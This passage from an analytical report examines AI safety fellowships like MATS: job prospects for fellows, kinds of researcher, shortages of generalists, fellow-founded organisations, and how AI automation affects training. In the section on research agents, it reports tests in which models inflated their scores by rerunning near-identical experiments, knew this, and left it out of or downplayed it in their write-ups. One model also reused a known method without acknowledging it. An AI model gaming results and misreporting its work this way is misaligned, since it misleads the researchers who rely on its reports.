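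The snapshot probably makes junior posts look scarcer than they are. Senior vacancies tend to take longer to fill, and a vacancy that takes eight months to fill is eight times as likely to be open on a given day as one that takes a month. About half the job titles also gave no clear sign of seniority, and some of those posts may suit a former fellow. But employers fill many senior jobs without advertising, which makes the advertised posts look more junior than the jobs as a whole.

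The job-board figures have similar problems. Employers may advertise one vacancy twice, or hire several people through one advertisement, and they fill some jobs through personal contacts. 80,000 Hours has also become better at finding posts, which may explain some of the growth. These errors could considerably change the ratio of three fellows to one post, but every new fellow could get a research post only if there were about three times as many posts.

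Not all fellows want a permanent job right away. Some still have a degree to finish, part-time participants may already have jobs, and about three quarters of MATS fellows go into the extension. A shortage of jobs in the first few months is therefore less serious than it looks. It becomes a problem if the extensions, grants and second fellowships run out before fellows find jobs.

### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

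Employers also want some kinds of researcher more than others. MATS divides them into three types, based on 31 interviews with senior people in the field in early 2024:

- Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next. MATS's main example is Ethan Perez of Anthropic.
- Connectors develop new ideas that link theory with experiments, and can start a line of research. MATS's examples include Evan Hubinger and Buck Shlegeris.
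- Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute more by managing people and projects or by communicating. Research managers usually belong to this group.

The categories are loose, and experienced people often fit more than one. In 2024 each kind of employer wanted a different mix:

| Employer | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
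| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

A small research organisation usually begins with one connector's idea, so it needs people to run experiments rather than people with competing ideas. One interviewee said a second connector would need really good ideas, and that many "idea guys" didn't have good ones. As an organisation approaches 20 staff, its founders can no longer manage everyone themselves, and amplifiers become more valuable.

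By late 2025, technical employers still strongly preferred iterators, and demand for amplifiers was growing. Most of the technical organisations interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, partly because AI would do more of the routine experimental work. This forecast is uncertain because the 2024 interviewees had disagreed about future needs, and MATS told a reader that it hadn't formally checked how well its earlier report had held up.

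Fellowships are well suited to producing iterators, because someone with technical skills can contribute to a defined problem within months. A connector may need years of reading and argument before producing anything useful. In 2024 many aspiring connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes, but few organisations wanted to hire them. Amplifiers usually learn their skills in ordinary management jobs. In an interview for the podcast Into AI Safety, Ryan Kidd called amplifiers the low-hanging fruit of field-building.

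### Too many researchers and too few generalists?

AI safety organisations use "generalist" for people who run programmes, recruit staff, manage operations or support an organisation's head. Many amplifiers do this work, but generalists don't need to be able to do research. Organisations that have hired for both research and non-research posts report, mostly from anecdotes, that research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while non-research posts often attract zero to five.

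Surveys of employers also point to a shortage. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) lists chiefs of staff among the hardest people to find, along with people who have policy experience, speak Mandarin, or have both European citizenship and knowledge of AI. In 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), Kidd names research managers, founders and executives who have managed at least 30 people.

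The fellowships may be partly responsible. About seven in eight fellowship places are for research, while only 43% of the posts on the job board require research skills. Zurek's figures imply that about 350 posts a year require operations or management skills. The non-research programmes had around 300 places for 2026, but many were for journalists, policy staff and founders. The mismatch is clearest among the 349 leadership posts, of which 52% required management skills and only 9% required research skills.

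Fellowships that select for research ability can also keep good managers out of the field. Someone who would be an excellent manager but only a good researcher may apply to several, get rejected and conclude that the field has no use for them. Employers may also treat a completed fellowship as proof of commitment when they hire for other jobs, which could give an applicant who did MATS an advantage over one who has managed people for ten years. Generalists have few comparable ways to prove themselves, and organisations hesitate to give an untested person an important operational job.

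Some experienced employers think researchers are often the right people to lead. One said he could train a researcher to be an adequate people manager, but couldn't give a career manager enough technical understanding to decide which research to do first. This is a good reason to choose a former researcher to lead a research team, but a weak one for roles in finance, events or recruitment, where technical judgment matters less.

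### Do employers ask for too much AI safety knowledge?

Other critics think employers create the shortage by rejecting capable people from outside the field. An operations manager at a think tank that covers dozens of subjects argued that a good programme manager could learn enough about a new field in two or three weeks, and that management skills are much harder to teach. An applicant who had spent 12 years building organisations reported being repeatedly rejected for lacking an AI safety background.

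*New talent is coming to AI safety* supports some of this criticism. It draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field. Five interviewees on the hiring side described questions that tested whether applicants knew the AI safety community, for instance whether they attended its events and used its vocabulary, rather than whether they could do the job. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. In a comment on the article, a public health worker said several people had told them that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety work.

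Employers reply that a newcomer can do serious damage in a small organisation. A programme manager there may have to make strategic decisions every week, such as which project to drop or which applicants to accept. Newcomers can take months to understand the field's priorities well enough to make these choices, and some never do.

People who hire for these jobs disagree about how long it takes to learn enough to do them. *AI safety is maturing*, an earlier article by the same team, draws on seven interviews and one written reply from senior staff at AI safety organisations. Several of them thought a competent senior professional could learn enough in weeks to do most generalist jobs. A reader who had run an AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand doubted this unless the newcomer had a lot of individual mentoring. Several leaders in Barnes's survey said a BlueDot course or a fellowship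 could be enough preparation for a talented person to do any job except technical research.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much knowledge of AI safety each job requires. An accountant needs little, while someone who chooses which researchers to fund needs a great deal. In 2024 MATS found that organisations often successfully hired amplifiers with little experience of the field. This is better evidence than opinions about how fast people learn, because it concerns people who got the jobs. It suggests that at least some employers now ask for more prior knowledge than they need.

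Large numbers of applications don't settle whether there are jobs for the people the fellowships train, because employers may have plenty of applicants who look suitable but few they are confident can do the job. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post, and employers spend between about 30 seconds and five minutes on each application. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked qualified, which is hard to reconcile with reports of none to five. But another organisation found that candidates with impressive operational CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did well.

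Employers with good contacts may not notice a shortage. *AI safety is maturing* reports that the leader of one small research organisation did not count hiring among their main problems, because a referral had recently filled their operations vacancy. Hiring by referral helps such employers but not applicants without contacts.

More training for generalists would help with this. In June 2026 Kairos and Constellation started the Generator Residency, a three-month programme in which 15 to 30 people run projects such as conferences or recruitment schemes. About 1,500 people applied, so plenty of people want this kind of work, though the number of applicants is little evidence of their ability.

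### Fellows who create jobs

Some fellows also create jobs for others. About 10% of people who finished MATS before 2025 co-founded AI safety start-ups that were still active. MATS lists Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex and Leap Labs among them. Other fellows have helped expand existing organisations. Kidd took part in the MATS pilot and, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, sent an organiser a document on how to improve the programme. The organisers invited him to join them, and he has co-led MATS since late 2022.

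Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo after concluding at MATS that the biggest problem was AI systems that only pretend to share their developers' goals, and that nobody was testing for them. Apollo had about 19 staff by September 2025, according to Stephen McAleese's count. In December, *Apollo Research (AI Safety Evals) is hiring across Evals, Governance and Ops* (Joping, 2025) advertised five more jobs, including Apollo's first in Washington and its first legal and compliance manager.

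Apollo has since begun to sell products as well as do research. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a company that can make a profit but has a stated public purpose. It set up a separate product team, which began with tools for monitoring AI agents. Apollo Research (2026) also cited fast-growing demand for its research and testing. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced plans to hire more people in research, policy and national security later that year. One fellow's project has led to jobs for many kinds of staff, and customers may pay for a growing share of those jobs.

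Timaeus grew out of MATS more gradually. Jesse Hoogland was in Hubinger's stream for the winter 2022-23 programme and its extension, where he became interested in how AI systems develop during training. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, he then helped to organise two conferences on related subjects, which led to a research agenda. He now runs Timaeus, which pursues that agenda. McAleese put its staff at about eight.

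Nobody has published total staff numbers for the organisations that former fellows founded, but a rough estimate is possible. If the 30 or so co-founders from before 2025 worked in pairs, and each organisation had eight staff including its founders, the 15 organisations would provide 90 jobs for other people, or about three for every ten of the 300 or so fellows.

Not all of these jobs would be additional. If a foundation would otherwise have given the same money to Redwood Research, funding a new organisation just moves jobs from one employer to another. This is less of a concern when the money comes from customers. New organisations also may not hire junior researchers, because a founder with a small team has little time to supervise them. But founders can become supervisors, as Hobbhahn and Hoogland did when they returned to MATS as mentors.

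Coefficient Giving wants more people to found organisations. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, lukeprog (2025) says the foundation receives no promising applications for most of the work it would like to fund. Unmet needs include better systems for reporting AI incidents and technology for checking whether countries are keeping to AI treaties. Staff sometimes design a project and search for someone to lead it, but this takes them much more time than assessing an application.

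*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, however, found no solid data showing a shortage of founders, and suggests that the real shortage may be of support for them. Both shortages could exist, because a funder may find nobody for the projects it wants while capable people with other plans go unfunded. Founding an organisation also suits connectors better than job-hunting, since small organisations seldom want to hire another person with a research agenda. The first fellows in MATS's Founding & Field-Building track finished the main programme on 4 December 2026, so it is too early to know how many will start an organisation.

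## Is it still worth training junior researchers as AI does more of the research?

Training junior researchers is probably still worthwhile, but mainly for the judgement they acquire, because AI agents can now run many of the experiments. The agents still give up on good ideas too soon and often overstate their results, so someone has to direct and check them. However, some forecasters expect AI to overtake the best human researchers during 2027, before next year's fellows could lead their own research. If that happens, much of the training will come too late, at least for fellows who want to do technical research.

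### The argument from short timelines

MATS's winter 2027 cohort runs from 19 January to mid-April. Fellows who take the extension will finish between October 2027 and April 2028. Some of the earliest MATS fellows became mentors within two years. At that pace, the first of the new cohort would be mentoring others by about 2029.

The AI Futures Project, whose founders include former Astra fellows, expects AI to overtake human researchers soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually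 all tasks before 2028.

The definition compares AI alone with people alone. A company past that point might still do better with both, so human researchers could still be useful.

The forecast also changed quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The forecast changed mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

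Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which matches 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. But METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. The same calculation then gives an AI contribution of 1.2 to 2.4 times, and the low end would be much less alarming.

The forecasters extended the recent trend in a straight line and got July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gave late 2027, and self-reported productivity gains gave mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match METR's estimate. At least three of these results rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so they are not independent confirmations. Outsiders also can't check METR's estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

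The argument doesn't depend entirely on this forecast, because AI already does much of the work that newcomers used to do. Jack Clark of Anthropic writes in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that most people he meets at leading AI companies now code entirely through AI systems, and increasingly also use them to write tests and check code. OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 workdays of AI agent work for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In June 2026 the agents' total was still below the humans'. But these figures measure activity, and an agent's workday may produce much less than a person's.

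Help Net Security also reports that OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile of AI use go through more than $7,000 worth a day at public prices. At that rate, a MATS fellow's $24,000 compute budget for summer 2027 would last about three and a half days, so fellows can't practise working the way OpenAI's heaviest users do.

### What employers expect

Employers whom MATS interviewed about hiring in late 2025 expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. They expected research taste, strategic judgement, skill with people and the ability to direct AI systems to become more important. Some teams at AI companies said their work processes had "completely changed" in three years.

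Interviewees also said that senior engineers were getting more out of AI tools than juniors were. Seniors could tell when an agent had designed code badly and explain how to fix it. Juniors often accepted the code and built on it until someone had to rewrite it. This is the interviewees' impression rather than a measurement, but it suggests that an AI agent doesn't make up for a junior's inexperience.

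MATS also told a reader that AI companies still wanted iterators, who run experiments quickly, but admitted that AI would largely replace those skills within a few years. The companies increasingly wanted people who could also develop ideas, or iterators with "extreme research taste". This is a problem for fellowships, which are best suited to producing ordinary iterators.

Automation could also change how fellows develop research taste, which comes mostly from trial and error. An agent that runs experiments in hours lets a fellow try many more ideas in twelve weeks. But a fellow who accepts the agent's analysis without question may learn little from them.

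### What AI research agents still do badly

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on AI chips, without internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

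GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous assessment. Its method also slowed training, and Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for this. Even that gain seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models then made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to score well by luck. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

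Models can fail to make a good idea work even when they have learned about it in training. Newer models that had probably learned about SDPO this way still fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly reconstructing SDPO, but didn't acknowledge doing so. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the method but gave up after several experiments with negative results.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could answer the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in a model's input data that could make the model unreliable. For each question, an agent using Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate credits for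 experiments.

The human authors reviewed the agents' two papers as conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, including fixing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Before the test, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents' initial ideas were also reasonable, and resembled the human authors' early approaches. But the agents rejected those ideas after small tests, often on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats or narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

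GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes on the second question, although it found a real dataset to work with. Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to inflate results.

The study was small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Some of its leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. The standard was also much higher than a fellowship expects of a beginner, since few fellows could produce a NeurIPS-quality paper in six days. Neither test measured what a fellow could do with an agent's help, which matters most for deciding whether to train fellows.

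The results suggest that senior researchers will keep much of their current work, particularly choosing questions and deciding when to start over. Juniors will do less engineering and more checking. A careful fellow could notice from an agent's logs that it had rerun an experiment until it got a lucky score. Judging whether a negative result is convincing takes more experience, and fellows will need to learn to do this sooner than earlier cohorts did.

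Checking agents' work could also take a lot of mentors' time. Kirgis and colleagues say grading an agent's paper in depth takes an expert days. At two days each, two papers would take about as much of a mentor's time as one fellow does in ten weeks. Mentors would usually read drafts less closely than that, but fellows could still save them time by rejecting weak work first.

More recent tests also found that models are weak at tasks requiring judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's tests of AI systems in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, asking models to design new evaluations of AI, a common subject for fellowship projects. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It would help to know how many designs by first-time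 fellows they would have considered useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

These results are hard to reconcile with the February 2027 forecast. In the median run of the AI Futures Project's model that matches METR's estimate, AI's research taste equalled a median researcher's in September 2026. Public tests may understate what AI companies can do internally, especially since Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues note. But AI could also double the pace of research at Anthropic while people still choose what to work on. People with good judgement would then become more valuable for as long as AI's judgement lags behind its engineering.

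### How soon can a newcomer be useful?

Commenters on Asya Bergal's March 2026 article on capacity-building disagreed about whether training junior researchers is still worthwhile. One guessed that perhaps half of the people who start seriously working on AI safety within the next year will always be worse at research than the best AI systems. This commenter expected AI to outperform top experts in 2028 and would already give less priority to the early stages of recruitment. The argument applies more to introductory courses than to MATS, whose fellows often already have a graduate degree or research experience.

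Someone who appears to be Bergal replied that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. Short timelines would therefore be a serious objection mainly to programmes for much younger people, such as high school students. Another commenter argued that newcomers don't need five years of research experience, especially now that AI models can fill gaps in their knowledge.

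The critic agreed about the five years but expected newcomers to need some minimum understanding of AI safety. Without it, they would only be managing AI agents, a job another agent could soon do. This is a good reason for fellowships to teach fellows how to choose and judge research, rather than to stop running.

Another commenter thought that very little of the good done by people in AI safety comes from their research, and that more comes from explaining the risks, finding ways to reduce them and building tools that help governments and companies cooperate. The critic conceded that the timeline argument is much weaker for policy and communications, but said that people who can't contribute to research will struggle to find mentors and collaborators. If most of the benefit comes from work other than research, funders should also ask why they pay for so many research fellowships.

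Policy work could become more urgent if the forecasters at the AI Futures Project are right that the AI industry should pause or substantially slow development and that governments should negotiate an international agreement. Someone would have to write the rules and check that companies and countries followed them. MATS fellows have begun this work by studying the power use of data centres. A slowdown would also give people now in training more time to become useful.

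The commenters also disagreed about money. One expected large donations from people connected to Anthropic, which would make good people scarcer than funding. Anthropic has since gone public. The same commenter wanted to start training people immediately because some of them would later train others. But training people to train others takes several years to have much effect, so it works best if the forecasts of short timelines are wrong.

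A funder can consider more than one forecast. Suppose a former fellow does ten years of useful research if AI progresses slowly and two years if it progresses quickly. The table uses the earlier cost estimate of $244,000 to $336,000 for each additional researcher, which includes the extension and assumes that half of the placed fellows would have entered the field anyway.

| Chance of fast progress | Expected years of research | Training cost per year of research |
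|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | $24,000 to $34,000 |
| 50% | 6 | $41,000 to $56,000 |
| 80% | 3.6 | $68,000 to $93,000 |
| 100% | 2 | $122,000 to $168,000 |

Suppose someone else pays the former fellow's salary. Training then costs more than funding an existing researcher, at Arb Research's figure of $80,000 a year, if the chance of fast progress is above about 80%. The threshold drops to about 70% if fast progress would leave only eight months for useful research instead of two years. The calculation treats every year of research as equally valuable, so training would look worse if work done in the next year or two matters most.

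### Programmes for experienced newcomers

Some organisations are now recruiting people who already have research judgement and teaching them about AI. In November 2026 Anthropic was taking applications for a residency aimed at professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and senior engineers. Applicants don't need a background in machine learning. Anthropic's reason is that as models improve, AI research depends more on framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing.

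Residents spend six weeks, three months or six months at Anthropic, with a mentor and time for self-study. They are paid at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, or about $40,000 to $58,000 for six weeks. Their weekly pay is four to six times the weekly MATS stipend for summer 2027.

Anthropic is betting that good judgement in physics or engineering carries over to AI safety. The residency may not test this fully, because residents work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined. Potential mentors include Ethan Perez and Evan Hubinger, who have also mentored MATS fellows, so senior newcomers may compete with junior ones for the same mentors' time.

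Anthropic has another programme for experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. The pay listed in *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* is $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, and Anthropic asks for a doctorate, a nearly finished one or equivalent experience. Fellows design tests and training environments that show how well Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reasons about questions without a single checkable answer. So they will use their expertise partly to improve AI at the kind of judgement at which people are still better.

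Anthropic still trains beginners. Its main fellowship has another cohort due to start in January 2027, and USC Viterbi (2026) tells students that they mainly need to be good at programming in Python and don't need a doctorate, publications or previous machine learning experience. Besides AI safety and security, the tracks include reinforcement learning and the performance of machine learning systems.

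The MATS Residency supports ambitious projects that may take years. It has three tracks, according to MATS:

- Bridge is for people with research experience in another field, such as machine learning professors or policy researchers, who need time to build a record in AI safety. It also admits former MATS fellows who are temporarily unable to join a leading AI company.
- Anchor offers a two-year staff research job to people who want an alternative to a PhD or postdoctoral post.
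- Incubation is for people starting a new research agenda or organisation.

MATS doesn't require residents to have formal publications, but they need a substantial body of work, and the Bridge track excludes people who are new to research. The first residents start in early 2027, and those who stay for two years will finish in early 2029, so the residency also depends on human researchers remaining useful beyond 2027.

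Smaller programmes are recruiting experienced people too. Larkin lists M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive, which helps technical people move into policy. Both came out of the Generator Residency. But experienced people give up more when they change fields. One commenter under Bergal's article asked why someone with long experience in public health should leave for AI safety. Another replied that two doctors with public health backgrounds were doing exceptional work on AI risk.

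MATS has also broadened its main fellowship. The Founding & Field-Building track, new in autumn 2026, prepares people to start or run organisations, so its value depends less on whether AI can do research. For the same cohort, MATS sought policy professionals with backgrounds in areas such as national security, US-China relations and nuclear policy. It still welcomed technical applicants without machine learning experience if they showed strong reasoning and research potential. MATS still gives most of its places to people at an earlier stage, with about 360 fellows a year if all three cohorts are full, compared with up to 30 residents.
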